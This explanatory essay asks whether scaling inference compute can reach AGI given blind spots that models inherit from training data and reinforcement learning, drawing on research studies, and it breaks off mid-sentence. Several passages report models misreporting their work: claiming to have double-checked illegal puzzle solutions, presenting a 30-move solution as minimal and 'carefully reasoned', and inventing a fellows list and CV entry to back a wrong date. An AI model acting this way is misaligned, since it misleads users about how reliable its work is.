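# Whether scaling inference compute can reach AGI given flaws in training data and reinforcement learning

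## What is the argument, and what does it claim about inference compute?

Inference compute, often called test-time compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses each time it runs, as distinct from the computation used to train it. Early large language models used little of it because they answered straight away, and an ordinary ChatGPT query cost less than a cent to run. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which writes a long stretch of intermediate text before it answers and scores much better on hard problems as a result. Developers have since extended the time a system spends on a single task from seconds to hours and, in some set-ups, to weeks.

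Some researchers expect further increases in inference compute to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Critics object that a language model picks up systematic faults from its training text and from the rewards used in later training. They argue that a longer run builds on the resulting errors, and that the model cannot find those errors because the same faults affect its checking. If the critics are right, then past some point more inference compute will not improve results on tasks where the faults matter.

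### How developers make a reasoning model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. It learns facts, styles and ways of solving problems, but it also inherits the text's errors and gaps.

Reinforcement learning comes next. For reasoning models the important kind is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code with a test suite. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, explained the method in a guest lecture at Stanford, and Liu, in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, sets down its aim in one line. For a problem x the model samples a written solution y, the checker assigns a reward R(x, y), and training adjusts the model's parameters θ so as to

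maximise E[R(x, y)], with y drawn from π_θ(· | x),

which is the average reward over the solutions that the model tends to write.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with a version of this called GRPO. The model produced 16 solutions to each question. In simplified form, each solution's credit is its reward minus the group's average. If 4 of the 16 are right and a right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, and training makes the text of the right ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the question contributes nothing to training. The reward depends only on the final answer, so when a solution reaches the right answer through a bad step, the bad step gets full credit too.

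The intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Researchers found in 2022 that a prompt could get an ordinary model to produce one. Reinforcement learning makes the model better at using it. During R1-Zero's training, accuracy and response length rose together. A reasoning model is a language model trained this way.

Extra inference compute can go into one longer chain or into many parallel attempts. In a single chain, each token depends on the tokens before it, so the model can try an approach, test it and go back, but the user has to wait. Parallel attempts finish sooner, and the chance that at least one is correct (the coverage, or pass@k for k attempts) rises with the number of attempts. A verifier, which may be a proof checker, a test suite, a person or another model, then has to pick the correct one. Without a verifier, a common substitute is to take the most frequent answer. *RL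 for LLMs*, Brown's (2026) slides for the lecture, gives the example of Minerva, a Google model whose score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with this method. The gain flattened out before 100 samples. Liu says this is probably because the samples are correlated and may repeat one mistake, and because the most common answer may be wrong.

### The case for more inference compute

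Brown came to language models from poker. In 2015 a bot from his group at Carnegie Mellon University played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost clearly. Until then, research groups had competed mostly by building bigger models of the game. The bot he brought back in 2017 did much more planning during play, and it won. In Go, the network inside AlphaGo Zero also needed search during play to reach superhuman strength. In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown said that in the games he had worked on, letting a system think before acting was equivalent to making the model a thousand to a hundred thousand times larger.

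Language models at first had no comparable method that worked across subjects. Brown recalled telling Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in late 2021 that AGI was far off because pretraining alone would become too expensive for anyone to continue scaling, and a general method of reasoning would take a long time to find. He now says he was wrong about how long finding that method would take. In his account, reasoning models give developers a new way to scale while they continue to scale training. According to Brown's slides, o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, and current scaffolds (software that runs a model in a loop with tools and notes) for days or weeks. He sees room to go much further, and asks what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

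Brown works for a company that sells the product, but public bodies have measured the same tendency. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that scores on software engineering tasks rose by about 25% when evaluators raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task. Around 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only in runs of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also found that an agent uses roughly thousands of tokens on a task that would take a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's. By those figures, many failures occur because the model runs out of budget. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Brown argued that evaluators should report a curve of performance against compute instead of a single score.

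He does not claim that thinking time can replace everything else. In the Latent Space interview, he said that a chain of thought would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, and compared it to asking a pigeon to think hard about chess. Thinking longer also won't give a model a stranger's date of birth if the model never learned it and cannot look it up. His other concerns were cost and evaluation time, since a three-week run takes three weeks to evaluate. He called the evaluation delay the strongest case for long timelines. The GPT-2 point matters most here, because if extra computation multiplies what a model already has, a critic only needs to show that the model lacks something essential.

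### What counts as AGI

The people in this dispute use different standards for AGI, and an argument that succeeds against one can fail against another.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses an economic standard. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports that he thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 there would be "drop-in remote workers", systems able to do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. To meet this standard, a system must work reliably for months and recover from its mistakes. The standard is lenient about everything else, so a system that fell for trick riddles would still qualify if its job never included them.

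In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Kaj Sotala sets a different standard, which requires a general intelligence to recognise when a situation is new and adapt its behaviour. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmark of visual puzzles, likewise asks whether a system can solve novel problems without matching them to remembered ones. The standard is modest in that a schoolchild meets it on small problems, but gaps in this ability count heavily against a system, and no amount of excellent work on familiar material satisfies it.

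The most demanding standard is innovation. Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, another LessWrong essay, suggests "innovative AI" as one replacement term for readers who already apply "AGI" to current systems. *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers* (2025), which develops the same outlook, gives the invention of information theory or category theory as examples of innovation, but acknowledges that it has no exact definition of the term. Very few people have done anything like this. The same essay imagines a system that has a 50% chance of finishing, within hours, any familiar kind of task that would take a person a thousand years, but that still gets 9.9 minus 9.11 wrong. Such a system would fill many jobs on Aschenbrenner's standard but fail the other two standards.

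### The objection in four premises

Critics seldom write the objection out in full. Put together from its various versions, it runs as follows.

1. Language models have blind spots, meaning errors that a model makes systematically and does not recognise as errors when it checks its own work.
2. RLVR does not remove them. It corrects behaviour on tasks that a program can check, and the correction need not carry over to other tasks.
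3. An error in a chain of thought affects what follows, because the model generates each later token from the earlier ones.
4. The model that checks the chain is the model that wrote it, so the check has the same blind spots.

Therefore, on novel tasks, accuracy stops rising with inference compute at a ceiling that the blind spots set, and AGI lies above that ceiling.

The argument claims that errors occur, that they accumulate, and that the model cannot correct them. Only the last claim implies a ceiling on what inference compute can achieve. Suppose a step contains an error with probability e, and each independent check finds and repairs that error with probability d. After r checks, the chance that the error remains is e(1 − d)^r. If e is 1% and d is 50%, five checks reduce that chance to about 0.03%, so a longer chain with more checking is safer. If d is zero, the chance stays at 1% however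 many checks follow. Real checks are not independent, and most errors will have a d somewhere in between, but the calculation shows that the disagreement is about how many of a model's errors have a d close to zero, and whether training or outside help can raise it. A system can still finish a task after making many recoverable errors, which are errors that the model or its tools can detect and undo later in the task.

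The conclusion also depends on what counts as "novel". Ruthenis holds that models solve problems whose solutions are in their training data, along with closely similar problems, and that people overrate models because nobody has a good grasp of what the data contain. This may well be true, but without an independent test of novelty, the same ignorance lets a defender of the objection reclassify any task as familiar once a model has solved it.

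### Sotala's sliding puzzle

Sotala collected failures that surprised him given what else the same models could do. The clearest example is a sliding puzzle with six named tiles and three empty squares on a three-by-three board. The task is to find the smallest number of moves from a starting position to a target position. He gave it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's model of early 2025, in extended-thinking mode. The chain of thought contained several statements that the model had double-checked the solution, but the solution was nonsense. The seventh move put one tile "left" into an occupied square and simultaneously into the square where it already was, and tiles disappeared from the board and came back.

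He then asked about move 7. Claude's second answer corrected one part of the description, again after apparently rechecking it, but kept the illegal move. Four of the other models he tried (DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5) each moved a tile diagonally at least once, which the rules forbid. GPT-4.5 presented a 30-move solution as minimal and "carefully reasoned".

An online solver found the true minimum, which is 15 moves. Adding up each tile's distance from its target confirms that nothing shorter exists. Three tiles are two squares away and the other three are three squares away, so the puzzle needs at least 15 single-square moves. Every model could have done this easy check, which makes the puzzle a good example for the premise about shared blind spots. Claude did spend tokens on checking, but its checking did not work.

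Sotala concluded from cases like this that the models lacked some general capacity to look at the problem in front of them. He had no doubt that a developer could train away the puzzle failure, but he doubted that this would help with the next such failure. A longer chain of reasoning would then create more opportunities for kinds of errors that no one had trained the model to catch. He gave about a 70% chance that reasoning models would leave this overall picture unchanged. He also said that a later model passing all his tests would not change his mind at all, since developers might have trained on them. That is reasonable, but it means his list cannot test his thesis. The only evidence for or against it would be whether new failures keep appearing.

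One more detail in the post sits awkwardly with the conclusion. When he began by asking Claude in the abstract how one would find the shortest solution to such a puzzle, it described a suitable algorithm. When he then gave it the same two positions, it wrote and ran a program and got 15. So the knowledge was in the model, and the original prompt had failed to bring it into play. (A commenter reported that o3 went straight to writing a search program when given the puzzle cold.)

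One commenter under the post compared the failures to optical illusions, which are odd but can be worked around if training supplies feedback on them, and said that so far only training models to reason at length plausibly did so. Sotala at first held that reasoning models did well at mathematics and code but had not visibly helped with his fiction writing, where Claude would give a toddler the inner life of an older child. He then assumed the opposite and asked how a reasoning model might succeed. He noticed that "let me consider this from an opposite angle" was itself a general-purpose move that a developer could teach, as was routinely asking whether anything in a draft seems strange or contradicts what came before. Claude had often corrected its mistakes as soon as he pointed them out, so a model that regularly prompted itself to check might catch most of them without help, and further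 training could then make the correction a habit. He edited the post to say that his confidence had dropped to "something like 30% at most".

The change rests on reasoning rather than a new experiment, so it deserves about as much weight as that reasoning, which is decent but incomplete. His diagnosis lists several kinds of failure. Self-questioning plausibly helps when the model has a suitable method but applies the wrong one. It is harder to see how it helps when the model has no suitable method or loses track of where the tiles are.

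Another commenter solved the puzzle by hand using only running text, as a language model must. The commenter made many mistakes, such as moving a tile into an occupied square, forgetting a move, and confusing the current position with the target. Errors accumulated for whole paragraphs, but the commenter noticed them and backed up, sometimes redrawing the board, and reached a correct 15-move solution with a stated confidence of 80%.

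### Ruthenis's templates

Sotala used Ruthenis's explanation of why the models fail in this way. According to Ruthenis, a person facing a hard problem builds a detailed model of that particular problem from the bottom up, while a language model works from the top down, retrieving the stored problem that matches best, filling in some details, and solving that one. Sotala gave an example from a story he was writing, in which two federal agents must investigate a haunted hospital. Claude proposed that they pose as health inspectors. Undercover investigators in fiction often do this, but these two had the legal authority to enter without a disguise.

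More inference compute gives the model longer to explore a problem and find templates that fit it more closely. Ruthenis grants that with a rich enough stock of templates the two methods would be equally reliable, and compares the difference to filling in a shape with a pencil or covering it with paper cut-outs. Enough cut-outs will cover any shape, but complicated shapes need enormous numbers of them. Strictly speaking, then, the template account implies that solving complicated problems this way would be ruinously expensive, not that it would be impossible. That is a weaker claim than the conclusion of the four premises, and falling costs per token could weaken it further.

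*A Bear Case* uses this account to predict that reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought would not generalise in any meaningful way beyond domains with easy verification, and that any improvement elsewhere would be of fixed size. Models would become reliable tools in particular environments but fail outside them. Ruthenis made an exception for mathematics, saying that the other predictions might no longer hold if chains of millions of tokens led to it being solved. By October 2025, *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers* was applying the same diagnosis to newer models. Neither chains of thought nor having several agents check one another reliably fixed the strange failures, and a model with time to reflect would often just repeat its mistake. Both essays argue from examples and the experience of using the models, and neither gives a rate for such failures.

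### Arguments against the architecture

A separate group of arguments concerns flaws in the network's design. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt divides thinking into shallow (recall and step-by-step manipulation) and deep (the unconscious search that yields a good joke or a new idea), and argues that language models are built for the shallow kind. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, is 96 layers deep and up to 49,152 units wide. Information passes through the layers once per token, so the model gets roughly 96 successive steps before it must produce the next token. That is enough to complete "23 + 15 =" but too few to work out how many steps 27 takes to reach 1 under the Collatz rule (halve an even number, triple an odd one and add 1). The answer is 111, which the model could give only if it had memorised it.

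A chain of thought avoids this limit, since the model can write down each of the 111 numbers in turn. Lunt accepts that this helps but calls it a hack, arguing that the network's working state disappears after every token and only the written words remain. This overstates the loss, because a transformer, the type of network in question, keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens at every layer and uses them when processing later tokens. Lunt also acknowledges that the predictions rest on intuition from daily programming work with the models.

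Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has used a formula to argue that the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. He also holds that an intelligent system needs an explicit model of the world. Brown answered in the Latent Space interview that language models develop a world model implicitly and that it improves with scale.

These arguments can be right or wrong independently of the blind-spot objection. Lunt's limit on depth would remain even if the training data were flawless, and a network with a quite different design could still learn all of today's blind spots from today's text. Overcoming Lunt's limit would require a new architecture, whereas fixing the blind spots would require better data, rewards or verifiers.

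### Three meanings of "scaling inference compute"

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three things that a developer might do.

The simplest way to scale inference compute is to run a finished model for longer. This leaves its parameters, and therefore its blind spots, unchanged, so the objection is strongest here. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a model can gain. They ran six models on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, up to a thousand times the usual allowance, and allowed unlimited resubmissions. In one condition the model was told whether each submission was correct, and in the other it received only an acknowledgement. They added existing data from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which AISI had collected with feedback on success. Larger budgets raised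 scores substantially in cybersecurity, research-level mathematics, expert-knowledge questions and terminal tasks. Feedback on correctness mattered most on the expert-knowledge questions and one of the software benchmarks.

AISI also reports in its summary that every model levelled off within its ordinary budget on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations scored with doctors' rubrics. It adds that compute helps most where an agent can run its code or test its exploit. This pattern fits the objection fairly well, but the premise about shared blind spots doesn't apply to a failed test run, which is information from outside the model.

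A developer can also train the model to make better use of a long run. R1-Zero is an example, and this possibility changed Sotala's mind. The argument then depends on the premise about RLVR, because a habit of checking learned from training on mathematics might or might not transfer to other work. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model had an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled human about 40 minutes. This task length, called the model's time horizon, rose to about 4 hours with 50 million tokens. Successive models also differ in their pretraining, so the difference between newer and older models can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, and cybersecurity is a field with clear feedback.

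For fields where a program can't check the output, Brown pointed in the interview to Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports. He called it an existence proof because people like and use it even though its reports can't be checked this way. Ruthenis was impressed by the tool at first, but then found that on familiar subjects, writing a report from scratch would be easier than fixing the tool's version. The tool's popularity doesn't show which of them is right about the quality of its reasoning.

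Lastly, a developer can spend inference compute on producing solutions, keep the ones that pass an outside check, and train the next model on them. The model then doesn't need to notice its own errors, because the check filters them out. *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers* takes this route seriously for AI research itself, where many results can be checked, such as whether the training loss fell, and a developer can replace an agent that gets stuck. It still gives only about 5% to the more dramatic versions of the outcome, and predicts that the end product will be powerful and peculiar but short of AGI.

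Brown likes the comparison with Go, where a program learned from human games, then used search, and finally far surpassed every human player by playing against itself. He also warned that the last step works because self-play in two-player zero-sum games converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, and that there is no such guarantee in mathematics. The objection here has to be about faults that a verifier cannot detect, rather than those that a model cannot detect. A proof checker will catch a bad inference, but Ruthenis doubts that anything comparable exists for judging which conjectures would open up a new field.

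## Which blind spots come from training data, and can thinking fill them?

Critics trace many of a model's blind spots to pretraining. A model minimizes its pretraining loss by giving each possible next token the probability with which it follows in the training text. A statement's truth matters only to the extent that people write true statements more often than false ones. This leaves several different kinds of gaps, and a longer chain of thought helps with some far more than others.

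### How next-token training leaves gaps

Some facts are rare in the training text or missing from it. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, for example, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) asked OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AAAI, a learned society for artificial intelligence. The correct answer is 1993. The model declined to answer when it thought briefly, and answered 2005 when it thought for longer.

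Other gaps come from errors that many people repeat in writing. Suppose that seven in ten pages that mention a certain date get it wrong in the same way. A model that has learned the text perfectly will give the wrong date about 70% of the time, and taking the most frequent of many answers makes the mistake nearly certain. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) lists societal biases and spurious correlations among the effects of next-word training. The correct information is usually in the text too, so the model may still be able to find it.

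People also seldom write down the intermediate steps of some skills. An encyclopedia states a fact without recording how anyone remembered it, so the training text contains few demonstrations of how to search one's memory. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia questions with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction raised recall slightly but consistently, by 1.1% and 1.3% on two question sets for gpt-oss-20b, but it lowered three models' accuracy on mathematics problems. The models were evidently not using their best recall methods by default. One possible reason is the lack of written examples, and another is that developers concentrate reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Ma and Hewitt also found that RLVR on recall questions can improve a model's recall.

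The last gap is the tendency to apply a pattern because it is common rather than because it fits. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, correctly answered 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit and appears all over the internet. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which is no harder, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. McCoy and colleagues found the same effect with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded a sentence correctly when the shift was 13, but when it was 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

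Accuracy depended on the probability of the answer as well as the probability of the task. Using the same rule, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of these tests on a preview version of o1. Thinking had removed much of the problem with rare tasks. For example, o1 scored 99.9% at forming acronyms from the second letters of words, against 100% with the usual first letters. The gap returned on harder versions, such as sorting a list of words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. Accuracy on ciphers also still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

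The cipher result is better evidence for the objection than a forgotten fact, because the prompt gave o1 the rule and a model can easily apply it one letter at a time. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1 may favour probable text both when it writes its chain of thought and when it chooses between candidate answers. The second bias would be a blind spot in the strict sense, because the check would be biased towards the same wrong answers as the first attempt. However, they could not see o1's chain of thought, so this is a guess about the cause. The model is also two years old.

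### What happened when 14 models thought for longer

Zhao and colleagues tested whether more inference compute helps with questions that depend on knowledge. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on many topics; 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people commonly want to know; and all 824 from FRAMES, which usually requires combining several facts. The models had no search tool.

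The 14 reasoning models all date from 2025. Some, such as GPT-5 and o4-mini, have a setting for reasoning effort, and others, such as Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, accept a budget of thinking tokens. For the smaller open models, the researchers added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop thinking. This method is crude, so those results deserve less weight. The researchers told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 got a different prompt because the original made them decline more than 80% of the questions.

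A grading model marked each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate in this study is the share of all questions that a model answered incorrectly, so a model can lower it by declining to answer.

Accuracy barely changed for most models. o4-mini's reasoning grew more than eightfold, but its accuracy hardly changed on any benchmark. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but no more at high effort. Gemini 2.5 was a partial exception, gaining over 6 points on SimpleQA when its budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the smaller budget had cut its reasoning off midway. It gained no more at 2,048 tokens.

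Hallucinations often increased with more thinking. On SimpleQA the rate rose by over 15 points for GPT-5 mini, 9 for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Two models, Grok-3 mini and a small distilled version of DeepSeek R1, hallucinated less. Both the increases and the decreases came mostly from changes in how often the models chose to answer. Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers on SimpleQA, 95% were to questions it had previously declined. In 93% of the cases where Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined to answer rather than giving the right one. Taking a majority vote over 15 separate attempts also reduced hallucinations, mainly because the models declined more often, and left accuracy unchanged for most of the models tested.

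The Mylopoulos question shows how extra reasoning can go wrong. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014 and gave up. At high effort, it tried 2008 and 2004, suggested that the award was "maybe in 2005", and then claimed to recall a list of fellows and an entry on Mylopoulos's CV that supported 2005. It repeatedly returned to whether it was certain, and each time it invented more support. Early in the chain, it also wrongly stated that the AAAI named its first fellows in 2001. That error excluded the right answer, and the model later repeated it instead of correcting it.

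Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. As further evidence, they report that on SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's wrong final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through its reasoning at low effort, but 17.2% of the way through at high effort. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the reasoning was over eight times longer at high effort, so the wrong answer appeared after more tokens on average. The model's repetition of the wrong answer with new invented details is better evidence, but it comes from reading a single model's reasoning, and they did not test whether removing the early guess changed the outcome.

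Turning thinking on made a much larger difference than extending it. The next table gives accuracy (in per cent) with thinking off (or at the minimal setting for GPT-5) and with short thinking, which averaged roughly 190 to 1,000 tokens.

| Model | SimpleQA, off | SimpleQA, on | FRAMES, off | FRAMES, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 16.9 | 32.8 |
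| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 50.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 17.0 |

GPT-5 declined to answer 75% of FRAMES questions at the minimal reasoning setting, so part of its gain there came from answering more often. Even so, a few hundred tokens of thinking doubled its accuracy on SimpleQA, where most questions need only one fact. Any explanation of why further thinking fails has to account for that early gain.

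### Why computation cannot supply a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation from information theory. The mutual information between two quantities, written I(A; B), measures how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, and is zero if they are independent.

Take a stranger's birthday that appears nowhere in the training data and that nothing else in the data gives away. Let c be the question, A the true answer, p̂ the trained model, T everything the model produces while it thinks, and R its final answer. The true answer can influence the model only through training. At each step of the run, the next query depends on the question and what the model has already written, and the response depends on the model and that query. So once the model is fixed, the true birthday makes no difference to the probability of any particular T. The final answer, in turn, depends only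 on the question and T, apart from random choices. This gives a chain of influence, A → p̂ → T → R, and a standard theorem called the data processing inequality implies that information about A cannot increase along it:

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c).

This holds for T of any length, so even a million tokens of thought, or a thousand parallel attempts, can't contain more information about the birthday than the model had at the start.

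A second result, Fano's inequality, converts this limit into an error rate. If there are m equally likely answers,

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I(A; p̂ | c) + log 2) / log m.

If a model has no information about which of 365 days is someone's birthday, the inequality implies an error rate of at least 88%. A guess would actually be wrong 99.7% of the time, so the bound is correct but loose. It is even looser when the model has partial knowledge, such as the month. The inequality then allows an accuracy of about 54%, although the best possible guess is right only about 3% of the time. The inequality therefore shows that accuracy has a limit but gives a poor estimate of it.

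The theory also explains why answering more questions can be harmful. If a model's accuracy cannot exceed 10% on some set of questions and it answers 60% of them, it will get at least 50% of the questions in the set wrong. Models have been observed to answer more often when they think longer, but the theory does not explain why.

The theorem is sound, but it explains the flat accuracy curves only if the models had little information about the answers they missed, which the study did not measure. Its theoretical model treats facts as unrelated, but real facts are often connected. For example, the year a person graduated helps narrow down their age. A flat curve might also mean that the model has stored the fact but still can't retrieve it with more thinking.

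### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to tell these cases apart by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and asked it, without thinking, to finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. A fact counted as known only if the model also answered four ordinary questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" reverses the statement that Oasis played its first gig there.

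GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without thinking, and 11% to 12% with thinking. Most of the difficulty with rare facts was in recalling them. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of facts stored fell only from 99.5% for the most visited fifth of pages to 94.5% for the least visited fifth, but the share of stored facts it could recall directly fell from 84.6% to 63.3%.

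In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of those not stored. This difference is expected from the information-theoretic argument. The 11% to 12% that remained out of reach fit the argument less well, because these facts were stored but the default amount of thinking did not recover them.

Most of the models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but none did noticeably worse when they could pick it from a list. For these facts, a model could recognise an answer that it could not generate, which is some evidence against the objection's claim that the check shares the model's blind spots. Thinking also narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

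These figures are a generous estimate of how much models store. Developers are likely to give Wikipedia priority in training, and the test supplied around a hundred words of the original article as a reminder. A fact that a model can recall only with that much help is stored in a rather weak sense, and models probably store a smaller share of the facts found in obscure sources.

Recalling a single fact involves no steps to work through, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. To look for the cause, *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler. The repeated words add no information, but each extra token gives the network another pass in which to compute. The benefit peaked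 at about 2,048 filler tokens on that benchmark and then declined, and it never matched the benefit of real thinking.

The rest of the gain came from related facts. The model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and got the answer. The researchers then removed the statement that gave the answer and supplied the other facts as context with thinking off, and the model again answered correctly. Meaningless text of similar length did not have this effect.

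Recall by this route depends on the accuracy of the facts the model states while thinking. On the SimpleQA questions, chains of thought with no false facts led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time, against 26.4% for chains with at least one. On the other benchmark, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which probably accounts for much of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared chains for the same question. Keeping only chains whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy on the SimpleQA questions from 27.9% to 31.3%. But the program that judged the facts could search the web, so this gain relies on information from outside the model.

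### Long multiplication and a search tool

Unlike the birthday, the product of two 20-digit numbers is determined by the question. There are about 10^40 such pairs, so almost none of the products appear in any text, and no model can have memorised them. But once c is given, the information-theoretic uncertainty about A, written H(A | c), is zero. The general form of Fano's inequality uses H(A | c) where the formula above assumes log m, so the lower bound on the error rate becomes negative and the theorem places no limit on accuracy.

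The model is missing computation instead. The school method takes 400 single-digit multiplications and a lot of adding and carrying. Every model has learned the tables for these operations, but there are far too many operations for one pass through the network. *Think Fast*, a 2026 study, found that without a chain of thought, the best models could reliably follow data through only five or six successive hops. As in Lunt's Collatz example, a chain of thought avoids this limit, provided the model makes few enough mistakes.

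*Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) divides tasks in a similar way. For arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code, the prompt determines what counts as correct, so no information is missing. Retrieval can supply the information missing from factual questions, but no added context can close the gap in creative writing, because readers disagree about what is good. Majumdar considers only the information in the prompt and assumes that the model's internal state has no other connection to the missing context. That assumption fails for any fact the model learned in training, so the version of the argument by Zhao and colleagues, which includes the trained model in the chain, suits factual questions better.

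Many real questions need both facts and computation. One question in FRAMES is which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. A model may have stored both dates even if they never appeared together in its training data. It can then deduce an answer that isn't on any page it was trained on. This is consistent with the theorem, because the answer was implicit in what the model had stored.

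The theorem also doesn't restrict a model that can search or run an experiment, because the chain then starts from both the model and the outside source, so the ceiling can rise. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions that need hard-to-find information. With a search tool, more inference compute raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut hallucinations from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised hallucinations by over 10 percentage points.

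Telling a model only that its answer is wrong still gives it outside information. A model that could guess someone's birthday and hear whether each guess was right would need at most 365 attempts. This may partly explain why McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback on correctness mattered so much on expert-knowledge questions.

### Which gap matters more for AGI

Missing computation matters more than missing facts on all the standards of AGI in this dispute. A system with a browser can look up a date, just as a remote worker can. People do skilled work despite forgetting most of what they read. The tests of novelty that Sotala and Chollet favour mostly put the necessary information in the prompt. Sotala's sliding puzzle gave both board positions and the rules, so a missing fact can't explain why the models failed to solve it.

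The main exception is information that nobody has yet. If existing textbooks are compatible with an untested drug being either safe or unsafe, thinking about them for longer won't settle the question. More inference compute can help design a trial, but someone still has to run it. Missing information is therefore a much greater concern if AGI means inventing things in the natural sciences than if it means doing mathematics or writing software.

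They also disagree about how much the lack of a theoretical limit matters. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if one exists, follows from axioms that current models already have. But searching for a 100-step proof with ten plausible options at each step means choosing among 10^100 possible paths, too many for any compute budget to cover. A system needs a good sense of which steps to try, and this is hard to learn from pretraining text because mathematicians publish the proof and leave out most of the false starts. Ruthenis's account of templates can be read as a claim that models lack this sense on unfamiliar problems. Brown's examples from games suggest that a system can acquire it through training and search.

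The o1 cipher results give the critics some support. The model had the rule and room to apply it, but it still did worse when the right answer was an improbable sentence, and new ideas are often improbable sentences too. But within a single generation of models, thinking had nearly closed the gap between common and rare tasks in the easier tests, which is hard to explain if the habits learned in pretraining are permanent.

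## Does reinforcement learning remove blind spots or add new ones?

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so developers can use it to correct the faults that pretraining leaves. The objection's second premise is that RLVR largely fails to correct them. Critics make three arguments, all based on how a training update works: RLVR only makes a model more likely to do what it could already do, it rewards right answers even when the reasoning behind them is wrong, and it covers little beyond what a program can check.

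### One training update

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm behind R1-Zero, compares each solution's reward with its group's average and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the solution's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

Here r_i is the reward of solution y_i (1 if right, 0 if wrong), r̄ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. For a group of G solutions, the algorithm then changes the model's parameters, in simplified form, in the direction

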